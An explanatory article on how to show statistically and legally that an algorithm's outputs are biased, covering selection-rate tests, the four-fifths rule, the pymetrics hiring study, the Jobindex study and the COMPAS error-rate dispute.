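# How to prove that an algorithm's output is biased and find what causes it

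## What has to be shown before an output counts as biased

Algorithmic bias is the unfair treatment of a group of people by a computer system that scores, ranks or selects them. Courts, lenders, hospitals and child-welfare agencies use such systems. Over 90% of US employers use them to screen or rank applicants, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (Xiang, 2021) recounts an early scandal at Amazon, where a recruiting model learned to sort applicants along gendered lines even though the company had not marked any gender-related feature as relevant.

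In statistics, "bias" means any systematic error, whether or not it harms anyone, but in ordinary speech it usually means a wrong done to somebody. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2025) traces how statistical bias can produce moral bias, and rejects the view that algorithms themselves cannot be biased. A more neutral term is *disparity*, which means a measured difference between groups in an algorithm's outputs, whatever its cause.

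The groups come from a *protected attribute*, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which the decision should not depend. *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) notes that the UK Equality Act 2010 names nine of them, while EU directives protect different characteristics in different domains. Even with an agreed list, the analyst has to decide where to draw the lines between groups. For example, people under 30 may fare as well as people over 60, while those aged 20 to 25 fare much worse than those aged 60 to 65. A system can also treat men and women alike, and Black and white people alike, and still disadvantage Black women relative to white men.

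### An invented hiring screen

Suppose a company uses software to screen 1,000 applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. Some have relevant experience and some don't.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with relevant experience | 300 | 200 |
| Recommended, with experience | 240 | 150 |
| Applicants without relevant experience | 200 | 300 |
| Recommended, without experience | 60 | 75 |
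| All applicants | 500 | 500 |
| All recommended | 300 (60%) | 225 (45%) |

What could this table prove? A rejected applicant from group B may point to the two percentages and call the screen biased. The company may reply that more of group A's applicants have experience. A statistician would want to know whether the next thousand applicants would show the same gap, and a lawyer might ask whether the software ever received the applicants' group. They are arguing about different things, because "the algorithm is biased" runs together four claims:

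1. The groups' outputs differ by more than chance would produce.
2. Legitimate predictors do not account for the difference.
3. The difference runs through a particular causal pathway.
4. The algorithm, rather than its applicant pool or its users, produces the difference.

Each needs its own evidence, because proving one does not prove the next. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* likewise says that no single fairness criterion is both necessary and sufficient, and that passing one test does not prove that a system is fair.

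### A difference larger than chance

Showing that outputs differ between groups requires the least data. Decision records with each person's group and output are enough, along with a significance test that compares the observed gap with the gaps that chance alone would produce.

Whether an output counts as biased depends on which decisions the analyst groups together. Bommasani and colleagues obtained about 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics had screened between 2018 and 2022, using online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants, a gap too small to warrant scrutiny under US guidelines. When the researchers analyzed each position separately, the gap disadvantaging Black applicants crossed the guideline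 threshold in 10.62% of positions. They could count only the roughly 40% of applicants who had reported their race, and they expect the true extent of the disparities to be larger.

That is good evidence of a disparity, but it leaves open whether the disparity is justified, because Bommasani and colleagues did not examine whether game scores predict job performance. If the scores do predict it, some of the gap might reflect something an employer may properly consider. Otherwise, an employer would find it hard to defend any gap.

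### A difference that legitimate predictors leave unexplained

A *legitimate predictor* is an input that the decision-maker is justified in using because it bears on the outcome the decision should be about. In the invented screen, experience is the obvious candidate. Two kinds of evidence help show whether an output is biased. The first is a comparison between people who are alike on the predictor. For example, a bank that may use income should approve men and women at the same rate within each income level. The second is a record of how the selected people later turned out.

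Statistics cannot determine which inputs should be called biased. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) judges a screening device by whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces US employment discrimination law. Some cases are easy under that test. For example, a fire department can require applicants to lift a certain weight if the work demands it, even though fewer women will pass.

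Harder cases involve a *proxy*, an input that carries information about a protected attribute. Postcodes and first names are familiar proxies, but many qualifications are proxies too. Xiang imagines a model that predicts first-year performance reviews and favours computer science degrees over economics degrees. Most holders of computer science degrees are men, so the degree may be both a proxy for sex and a useful predictor of the reviews. The reviews may themselves reflect the prejudices of past managers.

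Anyone who claims that legitimate predictors fail to explain a gap has to say which predictors count as legitimate and defend that list. Many people seem to think an input is legitimate if it improves predictive accuracy. Regoli and colleagues cite surveys of 2,157 online workers in which "relevance" and "increases accuracy" explained most of how fair respondents judged a variable to be, and "relevance" mostly meant accuracy. Regoli and colleagues point out that if every input that correlates with the outcome is legitimate, hardly any unjustified indirect discrimination remains to be found.

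### A difference that runs through a particular pathway

Two systems can produce the same disparity for different reasons. The best-known example is graduate admission at Berkeley in 1973. The six largest departments together admitted 44% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, but four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

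Choice of department is a *mediator*, a variable through which group membership affects the output. Sex has an indirect effect on admission through department, and would also have a direct effect if a committee marked women down for being women. Regoli and colleagues read the figures as showing no direct discrimination by the committees. They add that this does not make the indirect effect fair, since one can still ask why women applied to the more competitive departments.

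A *confounder* is a variable associated with both group membership and the output but not caused by group membership. Regoli and colleagues give the example of Amazon's same-day delivery, which once excluded Roxbury, a central Boston neighbourhood with a 59% Black population, while serving the areas around it. Amazon said that demographics had played no role, and later extended the service to the whole city. On Regoli and colleagues' reading, unobserved historical causes link residents' race to where they live, and where they live determines whether they can get same-day delivery. Changing one resident's race today would therefore not change that resident's access to the service. Someone who holds that race itself determined where people could live would call neighbourhood a mediator instead, so the classification depends on which account of history one accepts.

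Overlooking a confounder can invalidate a finding. A study of parole hearings reported that favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero over each session, then recovered after the judges had eaten. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes a follow-up which found that prisoners without a lawyer, who tend to lose far more often, came last in each session. The order of cases could therefore explain much of the pattern without any effect of hunger.

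Claims about pathways concern what would happen if a variable were changed. An *intervention* sets one variable from outside and lets everything downstream of it respond. A *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same person had that variable been different. The change has to be specified carefully. Xiang contrasts two questions about a woman whom a company did not hire: would the company have hired her if it had perceived her to be a man, and would it have hired her if she had been born male? The first question isolates the company's own bias. The second also includes every way her sex might have affected her schooling, choice of degree and career, and some people doubt that someone born male would still be her.

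Nobody can observe the same applicant with two different races or sexes, so randomised experiments compare averages instead. Researchers cannot assign race or sex at random, but they can randomly assign the name at the top of a résumé. Philosophers and statisticians dispute whether race itself can be a cause in the required sense. Experiments on inputs and changes made inside the model give the most direct evidence about causal pathways. Where neither is possible, a causal model can divide a disparity in ordinary records among those pathways, but the result is only as reliable as the model's assumptions.

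### A difference that the algorithm produces

An algorithm's output depends on who applies, and the effect of that output depends on how people use it. To separate these influences, an investigator needs records from each stage or a way to run the same model on a different pool of applicants.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) uses records from each stage of recruitment at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. It divides the selection rate of women in the CV database by that of men, so 1 means parity. Over 27 months, the ratio was 0.699 for the candidates at the top of the software's list, 0.813 for those chosen by recruiters who ignored the list and searched for themselves, and 0.854 for those chosen by recruiters who looked at the list and then searched. On these ratios alone, the software looks like the most biased part of the process, and combining it with human judgement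 looks fairest.

Recruiters chose which jobs to use the list for, often according to the job's difficulty and industry, which weakens the comparison. A better comparison uses only the 37,070 jobs where they consulted the list. In those jobs, the top of the list scored 0.710 and the people recruiters contacted scored 0.854, so the recruiters' choices narrowed the gap. It is less clear whether the software caused the gap, because the ratio takes all CVs online in a given month as the pool, and a run of vacancies in male-dominated trades would lower it however the software behaved. Parity at the top of the list also improved during the study although nobody retrained the model. Kaya and Bogers suggest that a change in the CV database may explain this.

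Running models on the same set of applicants rules out differences in who applied as an explanation for different results. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score 939 applicants with each of 495 models, including models for jobs they had never applied for. The study measured how often the same person is rejected everywhere, but the same design would keep the applicant pool fixed when comparing groups.

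An algorithm may also have several makers. For a pymetrics model, the employer chose at least 50 current employees as examples of success, and the vendor trained the model to distinguish them from random profiles in its database. A skewed choice of employees would look to an outsider like a fault in the software. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) recommends that the contract make the vendor responsible for training data and model bias, and the employer responsible for configuration and monitoring.

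*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises an older classification by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum that sorts bias by origin. Preexisting bias comes from the people who commission or design a system. Technical bias comes from limits in hardware or software. Emergent bias appears when a system is used in a context its designers had not planned for. Their example of emergent bias is a flight-ranking program that favours on-line flights (those with every leg on the same airline). It does no systematic harm among national airlines, but puts international airlines at a disadvantage once they join the listings. The code is the same in both settings, which is one reason the question of whether the algorithm causes a bias often has no simple yes or no answer.

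### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. *Disparate impact* means applying a neutral rule that has unequal effects, whether or not anyone intended them. Both doctrines come from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. UK and EU law similarly distinguish direct from indirect discrimination.

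*Mind the Gap* (2024) interprets disparate treatment in causal terms, as a ban on the direct effect of the protected attribute. Disparate impact may cover any causal pathway that leads to a large disparity, except where business necessity protects the variables involved. Computer scientists often simplify further and equate disparate treatment with including the attribute among the inputs. Xiang objects that intent is central to the legal doctrine, and that a developer may include the attribute to correct a skew in the data. Leaving the attribute out also does little to guarantee equal outcomes. The pymetrics games contained no overt demographic information, and the vendor tried to remove disparities from each model, but gaps remained.

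In a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff first shows that outcomes differ between groups. The employer may answer that the practice is a business necessity, and the plaintiff may then show that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. Xiang thinks this favours whoever runs the algorithm, since optimising a model for a sensible objective already provides a business-necessity defence, and a fairer model of equal accuracy would be hard to produce. The second reason may be too pessimistic, because Xiang also notes that models which weight their inputs differently can perform about equally well, and one of those could have a smaller disparity.

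An employer that acts on a disparity too quickly can also be liable for discrimination. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after they left only white and Hispanic candidates in line for promotion. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

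Causation has since become central to the argument. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court required "robust causality" between a policy and the disparity. In June 2026 the Justice Department went further, concluding that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. It also concluded that plaintiffs must show that the specific hiring practice directly caused the unequal outcomes and identify an equally effective alternative. The EEOC has sent a proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Title VII itself has not changed, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins points out, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue under it. A new federal rule ends disparate-impact liability under Title VI, which covers federally funded programmes, but the National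 Law Review notes that plaintiffs can still use data on unequal outcomes to help prove intentional discrimination.

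## Comparing how often each group is selected

A *benchmark test* compares how often decisions favour each group. It requires only a list of decisions and each person's group, so investigators usually run it first. The test is better suited to algorithms than to human decision-makers. *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Kim and Eisler, 2026) points out that a human gatekeeper's "holistic judgment" makes the source of a disparity very hard to isolate. An algorithm follows a specified procedure, and anyone with access can reproduce its outputs.

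### The size of a gap and the strength of the evidence

The usual measure of size is the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

In the invented hiring screen, the software recommended 60% of group A and 45% of group B. Group B's impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75. A ratio of 1 would mean the software recommended both groups equally often.

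The ratio would be the same whether the company had screened a thousand people or forty. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, an analyst can use the *pooled two-proportion z-test*. Let r₁ and r₂ be the two groups' selection rates, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants. The analyst first works out p, the selection rate for everyone together, and then z:

p = (r₁n₁ + r₂n₂) ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

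z = (r₁ − r₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The denominator of the second formula is the standard error, which is roughly the gap that chance would typically produce if both groups had the same underlying rate. By convention, a gap is *statistically significant* if z is 1.96 or more, or -1.96 or less. If the underlying rates were equal, a gap that large would occur in about 5% of samples.

In the invented screen, p is 0.525 and the standard error is 0.0316, so z = 0.15 ÷ 0.0316, or about 4.75. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about two of every million samples.

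Suppose the company had screened only 20 applicants from each group, and the software had recommended 12 from group A and 9 from group B. The selection rates and impact ratio are the same as before, but the standard error rises to 0.158 and z falls to about 0.95. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. This does not show that the software treats the groups alike, because 40 applicants are too few to tell.

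Chance affects how often each group is selected because it affects who applies, even when the same input always produces the same output, as in the pymetrics models that Bommasani and colleagues studied. A significant result means that a gap this large would be unlikely if it were due only to who happened to apply. It does not give the probability that the algorithm is biased.

The z-test relies on an approximation that breaks down when the numbers are small. A common rule is to use *Fisher's exact test* instead if equal selection rates would put fewer than five people in any of the four categories (selected and rejected, in each group). Fisher's test holds fixed the size of each group and the total number selected, t. The probability that exactly k of the selected people come from the first group is then

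C(n₁, k) × C(n₂, t − k) ÷ C(n₁ + n₂, t)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. The analyst adds up the probabilities of the observed split and of every split that is no more likely. The total is the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme if group made no difference. For the screen with 40 applicants, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.53 and the z-test gives 0.34. Both are far from the conventional 0.05, but the difference between them shows how rough the approximation is with so few people.

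*Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) compares two hypothetical firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, so both have an impact ratio of 0.67. One has 100 applicants of each sex, and the other has 10. The small firm hired three men and two women. If it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would have been 0.67 against men. Its Fisher p-value is 1, because five hires cannot be divided more evenly. Raghavan and Kim say the larger firm's gap is more meaningful, but its z-score is only 1.63, below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

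### The four-fifths rule

Disparate-impact law began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, when the Supreme Court held that employment practices that disproportionately exclude minority candidates can be illegal whatever the employer intended (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). Employers had been unsure which tests were lawful since the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment, and, as Raghavan and Kim explain, federal agencies had developed different guidelines. In 1978 the EEOC and three other agencies agreed on the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the *four-fifths rule*. Under this rule, the agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact and one above 0.8 as a sign that there is none.

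The agencies meant the rule as a practical way to decide which employers deserved their attention. Employers also had reason to care about it, because the agencies did not require a study showing that a test was valid if the test had no adverse impact, and such studies are complicated and expensive.

The invented screen's ratio of 0.75 is below the threshold. The version with 40 applicants also falls below it, though there is hardly any evidence of a real difference. The Guidelines say that a ratio below 0.8 may not show adverse impact if the sample is small, and that a ratio above 0.8 may show it if the gap is statistically and practically significant. They also say that the rule is not for resolving individual complaints of discrimination.

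Raghavan and Kim show that the four-fifths rule has never been the legal definition of discrimination, though many software developers treat it as one. The Supreme Court wrote in 1988 that the rule had provided only "a rule of thumb for the courts", and several federal appeals courts have since declined to treat it as decisive. Judges often rely instead on significance tests, with cutoffs of 10%, 5% or 1%, and some also ask whether the gap is large enough to matter in practice. A ratio below 0.8 can help a plaintiff, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient to win. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins and Chen (2024) criticise computer scientists for building the rule into popular fairness software without these qualifications.

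### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

Suppose a rejected applicant from group B sues the company that used the invented screen. The applicant must first make a *prima facie* case, which means producing enough evidence that the company must respond. The evidence is usually statistical and shows that a particular practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. With a ratio of 0.75 and a z of 4.75, the applicant would probably get past this step.

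To prove that the screen is job-related and a business necessity, the company might then present a validation study showing that the people the software recommends do better at the job. If the company succeeds, the applicant has to identify a less discriminatory alternative that the company refuses to adopt. Finding one may involve training other models and comparing their accuracy and disparities. Raghavan and Kim report that very few cases succeed this way.

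A benchmark test therefore matters mainly at the first step, and no significance level can settle the second. But the first step strongly influences how companies build hiring software. Defending a case is expensive, so companies have a strong incentive to keep plaintiffs from establishing one.

The federal government is withdrawing its support for the Guidelines. An executive order in April 2025 told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a lower priority. The government's personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from federal hiring rules effective 31 July 2026, according to the law firm NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. In July, National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its own version in November 2026, effective January 2027. Rescission would remove the EEOC's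 four-fifths threshold and its standard method for validating a test. The three steps would remain in force because Congress wrote them into Title VII in 1991.

### Selectivity, applicant pools and cutoffs

Most of Raghavan and Kim's criticisms apply to any comparison of selection rates, including one with a proper significance test.

One problem is that the four-fifths test's result depends on how selective the employer is. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first employer has a ratio of 0.75 and fails the test. The second has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, even though its gap is 17 percentage points and the first employer's is half a point. The second employer also rejects Black applicants 2.7 times as often as white applicants (27% compared with 10%), so it is hard to see why the first should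 attract more suspicion.

The z-test depends on selectivity too, because its standard error grows with p(1 − p), which is largest when the overall selection rate p is one half. With 1,000 applicants in each group, a gap of five percentage points gives a z of about 7.0 if the selection rates are 0.1% and 5.1%, but about 2.2 if they are 50% and 55%.

Very large samples cause a different problem, because almost any gap becomes statistically significant. Across all positions, the pymetrics models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants and 56.8% of those from Hispanic applicants. The impact ratio is 0.97, a gap few people would investigate. But with roughly 640,000 applications from white applicants and 130,000 from Hispanic applicants, z is about 10. Raghavan and Kim think courts are right to consider the gap's size and significance together.

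The ratio also depends on who applies. Suppose the company with the invented screen makes a special effort to recruit from group B and attracts another 100 applicants, of whom the software recommends 20. It now recommends 245 people from group B, up from 225, but the group's selection rate drops to 41% and its impact ratio to 0.68. Suppose instead that the company had discouraged 100 people in group B from applying, and that the software would have recommended only 10 of them. The ratio would rise to 0.90, even though the company had treated group B worse. The Guidelines recognise this and say that the agencies should take recruitment into account.

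When nobody has applied, it is unclear who should count as the pool. Raghavan and Kim consider a tool that searches a platform's profiles and shows a recruiter the ten best matches. The pool could be everyone on the platform, everyone in the same industry, or everyone with suitable qualifications, and each choice could produce a different ratio. The same difficulty arose in the Danish study of Jobindex, which used all CVs online in a given month as the pool.

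Many algorithms produce scores, so selection rates can't be compared until someone chooses a cutoff. If the scores are distributed differently in each group, the ratio of the selection rates changes with the cutoff. A company could pick a cutoff at which the two groups pass equally often, even if most of group B's passing applicants rank below most of group A's. Recruiters who then work down the list from the top could still interview group A's applicants at a higher rate.

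These weaknesses matter more when developers use the tests to build a model than when courts use them to examine one. A developer may test a model, remove the inputs that contribute most to the gap in selection rates, retrain, and repeat until the model passes. A model that picked people at random would be useless for hiring, but it would select each group at the same rate, apart from chance. The developer also chooses the test data. Adding well-qualified applicants from a disadvantaged group can raise that group's selection rate, and using a smaller dataset makes a statistically significant gap less likely, but neither changes which real applicants the model will select. Even an honest developer can only guess who will apply, and a model that passes in New York City may fail in Atlanta.

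Raghavan and Kim still think that comparing selection rates is a reasonable way to begin a court case. Nobody can observe how rejected applicants would have performed, so many other tests are unavailable by then. The comparison also doesn't rely on recorded outcomes, so it is unaffected by *label bias*, an error in those outcomes that differs between groups. For example, if past managers gave women unfairly low reviews, a model could predict those reviews accurately for both sexes and still be unfair. Checking the model's accuracy would miss the unfairness, but comparing selection rates might reveal it. Raghavan and Kim add that the threat of such comparisons may push firms to look for equally accurate models with smaller gaps. They would also test accuracy for each group before deployment, and they would still allow lawsuits against firms that pass an audit.

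### One vendor and 1,746 positions

Bommasani and colleagues applied the four-fifths rule and the z-test to the 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had screened, which 3,372,132 people sent to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Each model turned an applicant's game results into a score between 0 and 1, and they counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. They treated any other score as a rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

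Researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported only results pooled across positions, which showed no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny, but the results for separate positions look quite different.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.46%) |
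| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.80%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.62%) |

The affected positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended these applicants as often as they recommended the most selected group for each position, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

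#### How pooling hides a disparity

*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, Stanford HAI's summary of the study for general readers, gives the example of a vendor's software that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The two patterns can cancel out in the average across jobs.

Pooling can also hide a disparity that disfavors the same group in every job. In the following invented example, group B has a lower selection rate in both jobs, and both gaps are statistically significant.

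| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Group B's rate ÷ group A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80 of 100 (80%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Job 2 | 120 of 300 (40%) | 28 of 100 (28%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs | 200 of 400 (50%) | 208 of 400 (52%) | 1.04 |

The software recommends Group B slightly more often overall because most of its members applied for the job where it recommends a larger share of applicants. In the Berkeley admissions figures, the same effect lowered women's overall admission rate, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

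Something like this seems to have happened at pymetrics. The 11,513 missing recommendations are 7.45% of all applications from Black applicants. Adding them would raise the group's pooled rate from 52.5% to about 60%, higher than the rate for white applicants. So either the models for other positions favoured Black applicants, or Black applicants tended to apply where the models recommended more people. Bommasani and colleagues do not say how much each contributed.

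They also argue that US guidelines, which address adverse impact job by job, are better read as calling for a separate test of each position. Grouping positions by occupation hid the disparities in every occupation except architecture and engineering. New York City requires employers to have hiring software audited for bias, but the worked example in its official guidance appears to merge data across positions and even employers. An auditor who followed that example could have missed every affected position at pymetrics.

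#### Correcting for hundreds of tests

Testing every position separately produces false positives. If the models treated Black applicants no differently in any of the 772 positions, tests at a 5% significance threshold would still flag a gap, in one direction or the other, in about 39 of them.

Bommasani and colleagues used the *Benjamini–Hochberg correction*, which starts by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest. With m tests, the smallest p-value has a threshold of 0.05 × 1/m, the next has 0.05 × 2/m, and so on. The analyst finds the largest p-value that is no higher than its own threshold, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. Suppose five positions have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30. Their thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three are significant. The fourth would also be significant without the correction,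 because 0.045 is below 0.05.

The procedure is designed so that, on average, at most 5% of the significant results are false alarms. It made the most difference for Hispanic applicants, reducing the number of affected positions from 46 to 6. For Black applicants, 82 of the 136 affected positions remained, far too many to attribute to chance.

Whether to correct for multiple tests depends on how the investigator came to test the position. A person who complains about one job, without having seen the results for any others, needs only one test and therefore no correction, but someone who tests 772 positions and reports the worst does need one. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the uncorrected figures may be equally relevant to law enforcement, because the EEOC can choose to investigate particular employers.

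The correction does not remove every source of false alarms. The impact ratio compares each group with the group that had the highest selection rate in that position, and when a position has few applicants, that group may have come out highest by chance. This lowers the ratios even if the model treats everyone alike. It may partly explain why the average impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.839 across positions but about 0.90 in the pooled data.

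#### Small positions and smaller groups

The study tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. The analysis for Black applicants included fewer than half of the 1,746 positions, so the 10.62% figure does not describe all of them. Thirty is also a low minimum. If a position had 15 applicants from each of two groups and the model recommended half of them overall, the gap between the groups' recommendation rates would have to be about 36 percentage points to be significant, even before any correction. A finding of no adverse impact in a small position therefore means very little. Bommasani and colleagues think their figures understate the problem because of these exclusions and the missing race data.

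Sex made less difference than race. The study found adverse impact against women in 17 positions and against men in one. When it divided applicants by both race and sex, it found adverse impact against Black women in 56 positions, or 8.48% of those tested. Those 56 positions received 43.84% of all applications from Black women, even though 8.48% may sound no worse than the result for Black applicants as a whole. The share of positions affected can therefore be a poor measure of how many people are affected.

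#### Rejection by every model

Selection rates also cannot show whether the same people are rejected repeatedly. Among those who applied to ten positions, the pymetrics models rejected 4% for all ten, which is more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues ran the same analysis on an earlier experiment in which researchers had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was close to what would be expected from independent decisions.

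When pymetrics scored 939 applicants with 495 models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant, so it had not shut any of them out of work altogether. But in a simulation where people applied to a realistic range of jobs, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from every job below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

#### Causes and job-relevance

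The study gives strong evidence that many pymetrics models recommended Black and Asian applicants less often for particular jobs, but much less evidence about why. Bommasani and colleagues did not test job-relevance and had no independent measure of how good the applicants were. They could not examine how pymetrics developed its models, so they do not know whether it could have built a less discriminatory one at similar cost. They also do not know what employers did with the recommendations.

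Stanford HAI says that the tools "increase racial bias", but the study can't show an increase because it didn't compare the software with another way of screening the same applicants. Its summary also says that 26% of Black applicants applied to affected positions, but in the study 26% is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is 30.70%.

It is also unclear how many of the affected positions US law covers. Only 16% of applicants reported living in the United States, more than half gave no country, and London was the most common city. The four-fifths rule is a reasonable way to compare positions around the world, but any legal question about a London position that falls below it would come under UK equality law.

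## Comparing error rates and later outcomes

A gap in selection rates may reflect a real difference between groups in what the algorithm is supposed to predict. To find out, an analyst needs to know what happened to people afterwards, such as whether borrowers repaid their loans or defendants committed new crimes. The analyst can then work out how often the algorithm was wrong about each group, and in which direction.

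### Four measures

Suppose a court uses software that scores defendants and labels those above a cutoff as high risk. Two years later, the court looks up who has reoffended. Four measures are in common use:

- The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the software had labelled high risk.
- The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of people who did reoffend whom the software had labelled low risk.
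- The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of people with a high-risk label who went on to reoffend.
- *Calibration* means that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group.

The two error rates group people by what they did and measure how often their labels were wrong, while PPV and calibration group people by label or score and measure how often the predicted outcome occurred. A defendant who has stayed out of trouble may care most about the false positive rate, but a judge who has just read a score wants to know how likely the predicted outcome is.

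### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over these measures concerns COMPAS, software that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* kept the people scored before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction of reoffending.

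| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Higher score, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Higher score, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, COMPAS had given low scores to a much larger share of white defendants than Black defendants.

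COMPAS's developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), objected in its *Response to ProPublica* that ProPublica's statistics did not account for the groups' different base rates. It argued that the right test was *predictive parity*, meaning equal PPV, and that COMPAS passed. ProPublica's own PPV figures, 63% and 59%, are fairly close. Other researchers checked calibration by race and found that COMPAS passed that test too.

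*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found unequal error rates at every cutoff, not just the one ProPublica used, which some critics thought was too low. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to have received that label.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that ProPublica mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its data, so its two-year reoffending rate was 45.1% when it should have been 36.2%. This hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, because each covers only people who had the same outcome. It affects PPV more. If the overall error rates stay as ProPublica reported them, correcting the reoffending rate lowers the PPV for all defendants from 61% to about 52%. ProPublica's main finding still holds, but a higher score predicted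 reoffending less reliably than ProPublica reported.

COMPAS did worse on sex than on race by the kind of test its developer, Northpointe, preferred. Of the women it rated high risk, 47.5% reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. A judge who treated the label as meaning the same thing for both sexes would have overestimated the women's risk relative to the men's. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

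### Why the criteria conflict

Both sides of the race dispute could be right about their own measure, because the measures are tied together by arithmetic. Chouldechova gives the formula, which takes three steps to derive. Take a group of N people with base rate p:

1. pN people reoffend, and the software labels a share (1 − FNR) of them high risk. That makes pN(1 − FNR) true positives.
2. A share PPV of the people labelled high risk are true positives, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive.
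3. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, they can't have the same false positive rate (FPR). Suppose software that predicts reoffending has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in both groups. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 50%, 500 people reoffend and the software labels 300 of them high risk. A PPV of 60% means that it also labels 200 of the other 500 high risk, so the FPR is 40%. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 30%, it correctly labels 180 people high risk and wrongly labels 120 of the 700 who do not reoffend, so the FPR is about 17%.

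The developer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 17% and keep the PPV at 0.6, but only if the false negative rate rose to 74%. The software would then miss about three quarters of the people in that group who reoffend, compared with 40% in the other group.

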